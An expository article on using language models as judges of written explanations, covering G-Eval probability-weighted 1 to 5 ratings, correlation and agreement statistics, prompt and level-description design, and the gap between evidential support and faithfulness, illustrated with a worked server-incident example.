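# Language models as judges of written explanations: probability-weighted 1 to 5 ratings, their reliability and their biases

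## LLM judges, rating scales and the statistics used to assess them

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares texts in place of a human rater. Researchers write a prompt that describes the task and the criterion, add the text, and take the model's answer as the score. When the text explains a fact or a decision, the prompt usually also includes the evidence on which the explanation should rest, such as a document, case file or set of examples. Researchers often ask for a whole number from 1 to 5. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) popularized a variant in which the final score is the average of all five numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.

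### Why word overlap gave way to judges

Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference text, normally one written by a person. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of the text's words and short phrases occur in the reference. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, mostly measures how much of the reference occurs in the text. Explanations often have no reference, and Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) note in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* that researchers usually have to approximate one, for instance from user reviews. A good explanation also scores lower if its wording differs from the reference. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, Liu and colleagues found an average rank correlation with people of 0.165 for one version of ROUGE and 0.514 for their GPT-4 judge, where 0 means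 no relation and 1 means the same order.

That result is about summaries, and overlap measures do better on some other texts. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) scored solutions to German law exam cases, each of which came with an expert's reference solution. On 45 solutions that people had also graded, METEOR, another overlap measure, correlated at about 0.72 with the average human grade, compared with 0.76 for the LLM judge. German exam answers are much more uniform than most explanations. They follow a fixed structure and cite the same statutes, so a good answer shares a lot of wording with the reference.

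### Who has explanations rated

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two LLM judges a claim, a set of evidence documents, and another model's verdict and explanation. The judges rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including its logic and its use of the evidence, and did not check the claim against outside knowledge. These two criteria come close to measuring support, the degree to which the evidence shown to the judge backs what the explanation says.

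An explanation can be well supported by its evidence and still be false. When Shah altered key details in the most relevant evidence, one small model's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% to about 17%, while judge scores fell more slowly. Shah concludes that automated ratings understate the damage. Some of this gap is expected, however, because an explanation that closely follows altered evidence is well supported by it.

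Another fact-checking paper, *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), applies G-Eval directly to written justifications of French and German verdicts, scoring coherence, correctness and completeness separately. In research on recommender systems, Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 language models rate explanations of why a streaming service suggested a film, and had 216 people rate a subset of those explanations. The nearest medical example, *CliniCIRCA* (2026), concerns summaries rather than explanations. It compares the errors a judge reports in summaries of mental health records with those a human annotator upheld.

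Researchers who study the insides of language models also use judges to rate explanations, which in their case are short descriptions (such as "city names") of a feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to certain inputs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used a judge to compare such descriptions with reference descriptions on a five-step scale, and report 81.25% agreement between the judge and humans. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the judge instead receives a concept's description and a list of the words most strongly tied to that concept inside the model, and returns a whole number from 1 to 5 for how well the list fits.

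This line of work raises the separate issue of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation states the real cause of a model's output. Li and colleagues point out that a model's account of its own decision is often plausible but may have nothing to do with the computation that produced the decision. A judge that reads only the explanation and some documents cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful.

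### Pointwise ratings, pairwise comparisons and the Likert scale

An LLM judge can give a pointwise rating, which scores one text at a time on a fixed scale, or make a pairwise comparison, which names the better of two texts or sometimes a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences for training models, and pointwise scoring with grading and educational feedback, where the absolute level matters. Explanations usually get pointwise ratings because someone with a single explanation of a single decision has nothing to compare it with.

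Scoring answers separately and choosing between them can give different impressions of the same texts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of chatbot answers, chosen to be close in quality, 50 times in each format. When the judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the two answers in a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge showed a statistically significant preference overall. Yet the same judges often named a winner when asked to choose. Findings about pairwise verdicts therefore do not necessarily carry over to 1 to 5 ratings, which is a problem because a good deal of the research on judge bias uses pairs of chatbot answers.

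A 1 to 5 rating of this kind is called a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Its levels are ordered categories, often with verbal labels. Wardatzky and colleagues, for example, used a scale from "not at all" to "fully agree". The levels may not be evenly spaced, so the step from 2 to 3 may not represent the same difference in quality as the step from 4 to 5.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing. Each text has a hidden quality q, and each rating k from 2 to 5 has a threshold b. The probability that the judge gives at least k is 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b))), where a measures how sharply the judge separates good texts from bad. This probability is one half when q equals b. The thresholds are estimated from the data and need not be evenly spaced. For one judge they might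 be −2, −0.5, 0 and 1.5, which makes the band for a 3 a third as wide as the band for a 4. Anyone who averages ratings treats the steps as equal, usually without stating that assumption. Choi and colleagues also observe that models use the scale differently. One may use all five ratings, while another effectively stays between 3 and 5.

### From logits to probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and each digit from 1 to 5 is normally its own token. Before writing each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

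Suppose a judge is about to write its rating, and only three tokens have any real chance.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| "3" | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| "5" | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

For the token "4", e squared is 7.39 and the three powers add up to 11.11, so the probability is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of this probability. Model providers that reveal token probabilities usually return them as log-probabilities, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who tested 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*, report that most of those providers do not expose them.

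Temperature is a setting that divides every logit before softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution towards the most probable token, and values above 1 flatten it. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token, so this judge would write "4" and its output would not show the 24.5% probability of "3". The probabilities over all the allowed ratings are the judge's score distribution for that text, and the most probable rating is the modal score. Even at temperature 0, a judge does not always return the same answer, and Yagubyan suggests that the way providers batch requests and round numbers on their servers may be responsible.

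### Correlation and agreement

Researchers check a judge by comparing its ratings with human ratings of the same texts. They use two kinds of statistics, one of which is correlation, which describes whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

- Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of ratings fit a straight line, from −1 to 1.
- Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order of the texts counts.
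- Kendall's tau goes through every pair of texts and takes the share that both raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Whole-number ratings produce many ties, and Liu and colleagues warn that ties can push tau up without the judge being any better.

Agreement statistics describe whether the ratings are the same.

- Cohen's kappa takes the share of texts on which two raters match and corrects it for luck: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If people give 80% of explanations a 4 and a lazy judge gives everything a 4, raw agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.
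- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of raters, and its ordinal version counts a near miss as less serious than a wide one. *VEX-Bench* (2026) follows the usual convention, which treats 0.800 and above as reliable and 0.667 and above as tentative.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be much lower than raw agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa near 0.48. The correction for chance explains only part of that gap. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining difference may arise because the raw figure excludes items that people called ties, while kappa probably includes them.

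A judge can also do perfectly on one family and badly on the other. Take five explanations, rated by one person and one judge.

| Explanation | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 |

The judge rates every explanation one point higher than the person does, so the two rank the explanations identically but never give the same rating. Pearson, Spearman and tie-adjusted Kendall's tau all equal 1. Observed agreement is 0 and chance agreement is 0.2, which gives a kappa of −0.25, below chance level. Ordinal alpha is about 0.65 because the ratings differ by only one point. Simpler measures, which *M-GATE* (2026) reports alongside the usual coefficients, make the pattern easy to see: exact agreement is 0%, agreement within one point is 100%, and the mean signed difference (judge minus person) is +1.

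Whether the extra point matters depends on how the ratings are used. Someone who wants the best of five explanations would choose the same one from either set of ratings. Someone who accepts every explanation rated 4 or higher would accept D and E using the judge's ratings, but only E using the person's. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Judge's Verdict* with a hypothetical judge that scores consistently lower than people and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

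An LLM judge can rank texts much as a human does and still differ in the scores it gives. In *CliniCIRCA*, the judge's error counts had a Spearman correlation of 0.768 with the annotator's, but Lin's concordance coefficient, which also penalises differences in level, was 0.103. The judge reported an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than the annotator upheld, though one summary, with 100 errors reported and 5 upheld, probably accounts for much of that excess.

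### Repeatability, bias and agreement with people

Studies of LLM judges measure repeatability, bias and agreement with people, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. Repeatability is how closely a judge's scores match when it scores the same text again. If the judge in the table scored the same five explanations again and returned exactly 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, its repeatability would be perfect, but every score would still be a point too high.

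Bias is a systematic shift in the score caused by something that should not affect it, such as the order of the texts or their length. A repeatable judge can still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a repeatability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest they measured, and also the strongest position bias. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick each position half the time. Qwen's rate differed from half by 0.192, so it picked one position about 69% of the time.

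Random instability and systematic bias also need different remedies, which is why Yagubyan separates them. Running a judge many times and pooling the results averages out the randomness, but it doesn't remove a bias that shifts every run in the same direction.

A language model judge can agree with people and still be biased, since people may have the same bias. Wardatzky and colleagues found that human raters and language models both gave longer explanations higher ratings, and a shared preference for length increases a judge's agreement with people. Human raters also disagree among themselves, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

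## How the judge is asked to rate an explanation against its evidence

An LLM judge can use only the information in its prompt and what it learned in training. Liu and colleagues built the G-Eval prompt from six parts in a fixed order, and other researchers have since adapted the method to explanations.

### The G-Eval prompt

Their prompt for rating the coherence of news summaries opens with the task, which is to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. It also includes a request to keep the document open while reviewing, which makes sense only for a person at a screen. The prompt then gives the criterion and its scale, "Coherence (1-5)", and defines a good summary as one that has a clear structure and builds from sentence to sentence instead of heaping up related facts. The definition describes only a good summary, so the judge has to work out what a 2 or a 4 looks like.

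The judge writes the third part, a list of evaluation steps. Liu and colleagues give the model the introduction and the criterion, add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let it continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The researchers paste this list into the prompt for every summary. They call it a chain of thought, a term that usually means reasoning about the case at hand, but the model writes the G-Eval steps before it has seen any summary.

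The evidence (here the article) and the summary follow. The prompt ends with a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and the word "Coherence" followed by a colon. The next token should therefore be a digit, so researchers can read the probability of each rating at that point.

Two other prompts in the paper depart from this pattern. The prompt for rating how engaging a chat reply is uses a scale from 1 to 3 and describes each level. In its last step, the judge must briefly explain the rating, although the form has room only for a score. The prompt for hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support, uses a yes-or-no question instead of a 1 to 5 rating. It is the closest of the printed prompts to a test of support.

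In 2023 Liu and colleagues measured how much the prompt's wording contributes by removing parts of it and scoring the SummEval summaries again with GPT-4. The mean Spearman correlation with human ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.500 without the evaluation steps, and to 0.479 when the prompt was only a request to score the summary from 1 to 5, with no detailed introduction, definition or steps. The correlation fell most for consistency with the article, the SummEval criterion closest to support by evidence, from 0.507 with the full prompt to 0.421 with the bare request.

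These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the 0.014 difference from the steps could be noise. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-3.5 with the full prompt reached 0.401, well below GPT-4 with the bare prompt. All of these figures come from rating summaries, using models that are now several generations old.

### A prompt for explanations

The same layout works for explanations if the criterion is how well the evidence supports them. Suppose the evidence is a two-sentence report of a server incident, and two people have explained the incident.

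- Explanation A: "The disabled backups caused the disk to fill, and the full disk caused the restart."
- Explanation B: "The full disk caused the restart."

A prompt for rating explanation A could read as follows.

> You will see a report of an incident and an explanation of it. Rate the explanation on one criterion.
>
> Support (1–5): the degree to which the report backs the claims in the explanation. Use only the report, and ignore anything else you know about computers. Do not lower the rating because the explanation is short.
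>
> Steps:
> 1. Identify each claim in the explanation, including each claim about a cause.
> 2. Look for the part of the report that backs it.
> 3. Choose the rating whose description fits best.
>
> Report: The server restarted after its disk filled. An administrator had disabled backups on Monday.
>
> Explanation: The disabled backups caused the disk to fill, and the full disk caused the restart.
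>
> Form (rating only)
> Support:

The third step refers to descriptions of the levels, which would appear below the criterion. The table gives a possible set, with an explanation of the server incident that fits each level.

| Rating | Level description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report contradicts the explanation or backs none of it. | "A power cut caused the restart." |
| 2 | The report backs a detail but not the main claim. | "An administrator disabled backups on Monday, and this caused the restart." |
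| 3 | The report backs the main claim, but the explanation adds another important claim that the report does not back. | Explanation A |
| 4 | The report backs every important claim, but a small detail goes beyond it. | "The disk filled overnight, and this caused the restart." |
| 5 | The report backs every claim, including every claim about a cause. | Explanation B |

Explanation A gets a 3 because of its first half. The report mentions the disabled backups and the full disk but doesn't connect them. A judge that only checks whether the report mentions each event in the explanation would find nothing wrong with A, so the descriptions for 3 and 5 have to cover causes as well as facts.

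Explanation A could still be true. Some databases keep their transaction logs until a backup has run, so disabling backups can fill a disk. A judge might use this fact to give A a 4 or a 5, so the prompt restricts it to the report. The 5 for explanation B is also open to dispute, because the report puts the restart after the full disk without stating that one caused the other. Most readers would infer that the full disk caused the restart, but a strict judge could give B a 4. If that matters, whoever writes the prompt can add a rule on how much inference counts as support, or include the server's log entry for the restart in the evidence.

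### Two published prompts

Researchers often have explanations rated for qualities other than how well the evidence supports them. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang et al., 2025) trained a small model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain its decision, then had GPT-4.1 rate the explanations from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada et al., 2025) used LLM judges to score explanations of why small language models gave particular answers, many of which were wrong. In one example, a model is told that the speaker is in a forest and sees a trunk, but it answers yes when asked whether the trunk is a car part.

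| | Liu and colleagues (coherence) | Si and colleagues | Bhatia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to rate | News summary | Explanation of a verdict on a claim | Explanation of a model's answer |
| Material for comparison | The article | The claim and the document | The model's prompt and its answer |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 on each of three criteria | 0 to 10, from parts worth 4, 4 and 2 points |
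| Level descriptions | None | None | Five bands of scores |
| Output | One score | Three scores | One score, then a short justification |

The *FaithLens* prompt defines what a good explanation does on each of three criteria, but it does not describe the five rating levels. None of the criteria measures whether the evidence supports the explanation. Informativeness comes closest, since its definition mentions explicit evidence, but it also rewards detail that the conclusion does not strictly need. Explanation A could easily score higher than B on this prompt because it is just as readable and covers both facts in the report.

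The *FaithLens* judge is also told that the model's verdict is correct. This is accurate, because Si and colleagues rated only the explanations of correct verdicts. But a model can give an unsupported reason for a correct verdict, and a judge that knows the verdict is correct may check the reason less carefully.

Bhatia and colleagues give their judge much more guidance. An explanation can earn up to 4 points for identifying the parts of the prompt that probably drove the answer, up to 4 for giving a plausible mechanism, and up to 2 for being specific and free of contradictions. For example, an explanation that mentions some relevant evidence but misses important causes or tells a generic story should score 4 to 6. The judge returns the total without the three component scores, so a reader cannot tell where an explanation lost points. The judge writes its justification after the number, so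 the justification cannot have helped it choose the number.

### Whether level descriptions help

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested how much guidance judges need, using eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. Each judge was given three prompts. The first asked for the general quality of the text from 1 to 5. The second added only the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The third added a definition of the criterion and a description of each level. The table shows the Pearson correlation with human ratings for five of the judges, averaged over the datasets.

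| Judge | General quality | Name of criterion | Definition and level descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4-Turbo did almost no better with the full descriptions of the criteria than with their names alone. The two small general-purpose models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, improved more, while Phi-3 got worse. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already interpret these criteria much as humans do.

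The effect of the full descriptions also varied with the kind of text. Averaged over judges, they raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories and from 0.349 to 0.392 on step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, the texts in the study most like explanations. On the SummEval summaries, the gain was only 0.007. For groundedness, which is how well a chat reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation fell from 0.365 to 0.318, and three of the other five judges also did worse. Groundedness is similar to support, so these results give no firm reason to expect level descriptions to improve ratings of support.

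The comparison cannot separate the effect of the definition from that of the level descriptions, because the third prompt introduced both. Murugadoss and colleagues also report only correlation, not agreement. Level descriptions are largely meant to fix what a 3 stands for, and they could do this better without changing the correlation. Anyone who uses a fixed rating as the cutoff for accepting explanations therefore still has reason to write level descriptions and to check the results against some human ratings. The order in which the prompt lists the levels can also affect the ratings, which is a form of position bias.

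Better descriptions also cannot make up for a judge that cannot follow the material. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of logical correctness correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. Murugadoss and colleagues found that every judge except GPT-4-Turbo mostly gave high scores, even to solutions that people had marked as wrong. They suspect that a judge must be able to solve a problem to grade an answer to it.

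### Support and faithfulness to the process

The server example shows why even a perfect judge of support cannot assess faithfulness. Suppose two AI systems read the server report, name the full disk as the cause of the restart, and give explanation B as their reason. The first system reached its answer from the sentence about the disk. The second names the disk as the cause of every restart, whatever the report contains. The judge receives the same report and explanation in both cases, so it has no basis for rating them differently. Explanation B deserves a 5 for support both times, but it is faithful only to the first system's process.

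In the prompt by Bhatia and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if it identifies the evidence the model "likely used" and describes a mechanism that plausibly accounts for the answer. The judge has no access to the model's internal activity, so it can only assess how plausible the explanation is, even though the criterion is called "faithfulness".

One of their own examples shows how this can go wrong. A prompt states that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra, then asks whether the capital of Chad is now Canberra. The model answers no. The explanation attributes this answer to real-world geography, and the LLM judges gave it 2.15 out of 10, saying the model should have relied on the announcement. But the model evidently did not follow the announcement, and its knowledge of real geography is a likely reason. The judges may have given the true explanation a low score because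 it described a mistake. A small informal group of human raters gave it 3.30, so people may have made the same error.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

An explanation that captures how a model works should let a reader predict what the model will do in a new situation. Researchers call this simulatability. In the server example, explanation B implies that the system would give a different answer if the report did not mention the disk. Deleting the sentence about the disk and running both systems again would show which one always gives the disk as the cause.

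Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested explanations of three programs trained to play a survival game, one to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. They had language models answer 41 questions about the programs, such as why a program made a pickaxe instead of a sword. Another language model then wrote five predictions from each explanation. Each prediction consisted of a claim from the explanation, a change to the game and the action the program should then take. The researchers made the change, ran the program and counted how many predictions came true.

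A judge also rated the same explanations in the G-Eval manner, using probability-weighted scores from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. Explanations from a language model with no tools for examining the game-playing program scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, equivalent to more than 4.9 out of 5, and 0.85 for informativeness. Only 14% of the predictions from these explanations came true. Explanations can therefore get near-perfect ratings for fluency and relevance and still be wrong about the program. The judge did not rate support, so the experiment does not show how a support rating would have fared.

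Prediction tests also have problems. In this version, the tests come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. The reader may also predict correctly without the explanation. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on programs that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, where guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 for the researchers' own method. It probably used general knowledge of what usually predicts diabetes or reoffending, which largely matched the patterns the programs had learned.

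Si and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained *FaithLens*. They rewarded an explanation if it enabled a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reach the correct verdict. When they used a much stronger model as the reader, the average rating of the resulting explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5 out of 100. They think the stronger reader could ignore a poor explanation and still get the verdict right, so poor explanations were rewarded too. Their test also measures whether an explanation leads a reader to the correct answer, while a test of faithfulness has to measure whether it leads the reader to what the model actually does.

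### Checking claim by claim

The judge can also split the explanation into separate claims and check each one. Explanation A contains two claims about causes. The report supports the one about the restart but not the one about the backups. This is more useful than a rating of 3 because it shows which sentence needs correcting.

Splitting does not always make a judge more accurate. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 break each claim in their fact-checking datasets into two to four smaller facts, and counted a claim as supported only if every fact was. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, rose from 76.1 to 76.6, while GPT-5.2's fell from 86.1 to 85.9. The cost rose by a factor of two to four. However, most of these claims were already short. Splitting may help more with a page-long explanation, because a judge assessing it all at once has more opportunity to overlook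 something.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that a single overall score can miss false details. In the study, one system describes a language model's internal activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The description is scored by the quality of the reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions scored 0.84. Dingeto then replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, which noticeably changed the score for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that matter. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general topic. No LLM judge produced this score, but a single 1 to 5 rating of a long explanation could miss false details in the same way.

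Claim-by-claim checks can also assess faithfulness to the process if the checker tests the claims on the program being explained. In the method that Kim and colleagues propose, a language model lists the claims in a draft explanation and marks those that rest on unreliable evidence or on its own assumptions. It then tests each marked claim with up to three queries. For example, if the draft says that the program made a stone pickaxe because it planned to gather iron, the language model can remove the iron from the game and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. The language model drops or rewrites claims that fail and presents unclear ones as uncertain.

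Adding these checks raised the share of correct predictions from 0.17 to 0.46. When the language model reflected on its draft and revised it without any tests, the share was only 0.18. This fits the argument that nobody can establish faithfulness from the text alone. The gain may be overstated, because the checks and the prediction test both edit the game, which may favour explanations that have passed the checks. The checks also increased usage from 14,900 to about 38,700 tokens per question. Ratings for relevance and fluency stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 with or without the checks, so a judge rating only those qualities would have missed the improvement.

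Both prediction tests and checks of this kind require researchers to rerun the model on altered inputs. They can't do this for a doctor's written reasons for a past decision, or for the output of a model that is no longer available. In those cases, a judge has only the documents and can rate only how well they support the explanation.

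## How token probabilities become a weighted score

The prompt in the server example ends with "Support:", so the next token should be the judge's rating. Liu and colleagues use the probabilities of the five ratings at that point to replace the single written number with an average:

> score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

"G-Eval: NLG Evaluation using GPT-4 with Better Human Alignment" gives two reasons for averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. On some tasks one number dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the ratings vary little and correlate poorly with human ratings. Models also tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which leaves many texts tied. A weighted average can fall anywhere between 1 and 5, so it can separate two explanations that would both get a 4.

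### The calculation step by step

1. Find the position at which the judge writes its rating, and read the log-probabilities of the possible tokens there.
2. Raise e to the power of each log-probability to get the probability.
3. Keep the tokens that stand for a rating from 1 to 5.
4. Add up the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same rating, such as "4" with and without a space in front.
5. Divide each of the five totals by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This step is called renormalisation.
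6. Multiply each rating by its probability and add the results.

The table shows these steps for explanation A, that the disabled backups filled the disk. All probabilities in the server example are invented.

| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Counts as | Share after renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | −0.80 | 0.450 | 4 | 0.55 (with the next row) |
| " 4" (with a space) | −3.10 | 0.045 | 4 | |
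| "3" | −1.49 | 0.225 | 3 | 0.25 |
| "5" | −2.00 | 0.135 | 5 | 0.15 |
| "2" | −3.32 | 0.036 | 2 | 0.04 |
| "1" | −4.71 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.01 |
| "The" | −2.81 | 0.060 | nothing | |
| An asterisk, for bold type | −3.22 | 0.040 | nothing | |

The weighted score is 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.75 + 2.20 + 0.75 = 3.79.

The rating tokens hold only 90% of the probability here, so without renormalisation A's score would be 0.9 × 3.79 = 3.41 instead of 3.79. The missing 10% is the probability that the judge starts with a word or some formatting, which has nothing to do with the explanation's quality. The error can also change the order of two explanations. If another explanation had a renormalised score of 4.23 but its rating tokens held only 80% of the probability, its sum would be 3.38, slightly below A's. Liu and colleagues' published formula omits renormalisation, so it gives the right result only if the five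 probabilities already add up to 1.

Renormalisation can also make a meaningless score look normal. If the rating tokens hold only 3% of the probability, the judge was almost certainly about to write something else, perhaps a refusal or a sentence of explanation, but dividing their probabilities by 0.03 still produces a score between 1 and 5. Their combined probability is therefore worth recording before the division, so that texts for which it is low can be set aside.

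The third step depends on a rule for which tokens count. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) examines this problem with judges that answer YES or NO when asked whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, then renormalise over the two totals. On the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a loose rule that accepts any token starting with "no" matches 765 tokens, including " not" and " November". The choice of rule hardly mattered in practice. Across three models and two sets of problems, a loose rule and an exact one differed by at most 0.0011 in AUROC, the chance that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one. For ratings, the equivalent mistake would be to count "10" or "1st" as a 1.

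If a judge would write "4.5", the calculation counts the answer as a 4 because its first token is "4". Asking for a whole number in the prompt makes such answers less likely.

### Two explanations with the same modal score

Explanation B states only that the full disk caused the restart. Suppose the judge gives the two explanations these probabilities after renormalisation.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Modal score | Weighted score |
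|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.79 |
| Explanation B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.23 |

A judge that writes its most probable rating gives both explanations a 4, so A loses no points for its unsupported claim about the backups. The weighted scores differ by 0.44 because the judge puts more of the remaining probability on lower ratings for A, mainly 3, and on 5 for B. According to the level descriptions in the prompt, A should get a 3 and B a 5. Weighting moves both scores towards these ratings, but each is still off by more than three quarters of a point.

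Weighting adds little to a score unless the judge divides its probability among several ratings. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate what 1,416 European companies reported about their emissions targets, using probability-weighted scores from 1 to 5. Most scores were close to whole numbers because the judge nearly always put almost all the probability on one rating. Gulati and Wunder found the same pattern with yes-or-no verdicts. The probability of YES was within 0.02 of 0 or 1 for 68% to 96% of verdicts, depending on the model and the problems.

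Weighted scores can differ by only hundredths or thousandths of a point. A ranking can use these differences, but they may reflect trivial features of the wording. Some scores still tie exactly because computers store probabilities with limited precision. Gemma 3 gave 1,319 maths solutions only 144 distinct scores, and 64 solutions received the same one, though this still separates solutions far better than a verdict with two possible values.

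### Why the mean, and not the median or the mode

Suppose the judge's probabilities match the distribution of people's ratings for explanation A. The best guess at a randomly chosen person's rating then depends on how errors are penalised.

Under squared error, the penalty is the square of the distance between the guess g and the person's rating k. The expected penalty is the sum of p(k) × (k − g)² over the five ratings. Let m be the mean, and write k − g as (k − m) + (m − g). After squaring and summing, the cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean average to zero, which leaves:

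> expected penalty = variance of the ratings + (m − g)²

The guess affects only the second term, which is zero when g equals m. The best guess is therefore the mean, which is the weighted score.

Under absolute error, the penalty is the distance between the guess and the rating. Raising the guess slightly moves it away from every rating below it and closer to every rating above it by the same amount. This lowers the expected penalty as long as more than half of the probability lies above the guess, so the best guess is the median. For A, the ratings up to 3 have 30% of the probability and those up to 4 have 85%, so the median is 4.

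If only an exact match counts, a guess of k is wrong with probability 1 − p(k). The best guess is the most probable rating, or mode, which is also 4.

| Guess for A | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of missing the exact rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 75% |
| 3.79 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 45% |

The weighted score has a slightly lower squared error than the other two. It can never match a whole-number rating exactly, so computing exact agreement or Cohen's kappa requires rounding it first. The rounded score can differ from the modal score. For example, if ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45, the mean is 3.95, which rounds to 4, although the modal score is 5 and 4 has a probability of only 0.15.

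Someone who accepts explanations rated 4 or higher can add the probabilities of 4 and 5. The total is 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B, so a rule that requires at least 0.80 would accept only B.

The argument for the mean depends on the judge's probabilities resembling the spread of human ratings, which the calculation does not ensure. If most people gave A a 3, the best guess would be close to 3, whatever the judge's mean. The near-certain ratings that Chuang and colleagues observed are a reason to doubt this resemblance, because people often disagree considerably, as the law exam graders in Hufeld's study did. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

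The prompt also affects the probabilities. When Chuang and colleagues added descriptions of the rating levels, ratings near 3 became less common and ratings near 2 and 4 more common for the same company reports. People who read the new descriptions might have changed their ratings too, but Chuang and colleagues did not test this.

The argument also does not prove that weighting will raise rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, so we have to measure whether weighting improves agreement with people.

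### What the average leaves out

A judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 produces a weighted score of 3, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 3. The first judge might be rating an explanation with a single claim that the report supports on one reading and contradicts on another. The second might have found a supported main claim with an unsupported addition, which the server prompt defines as a 3. A person should probably check the first explanation, but the weighted score alone doesn't distinguish it from the second.

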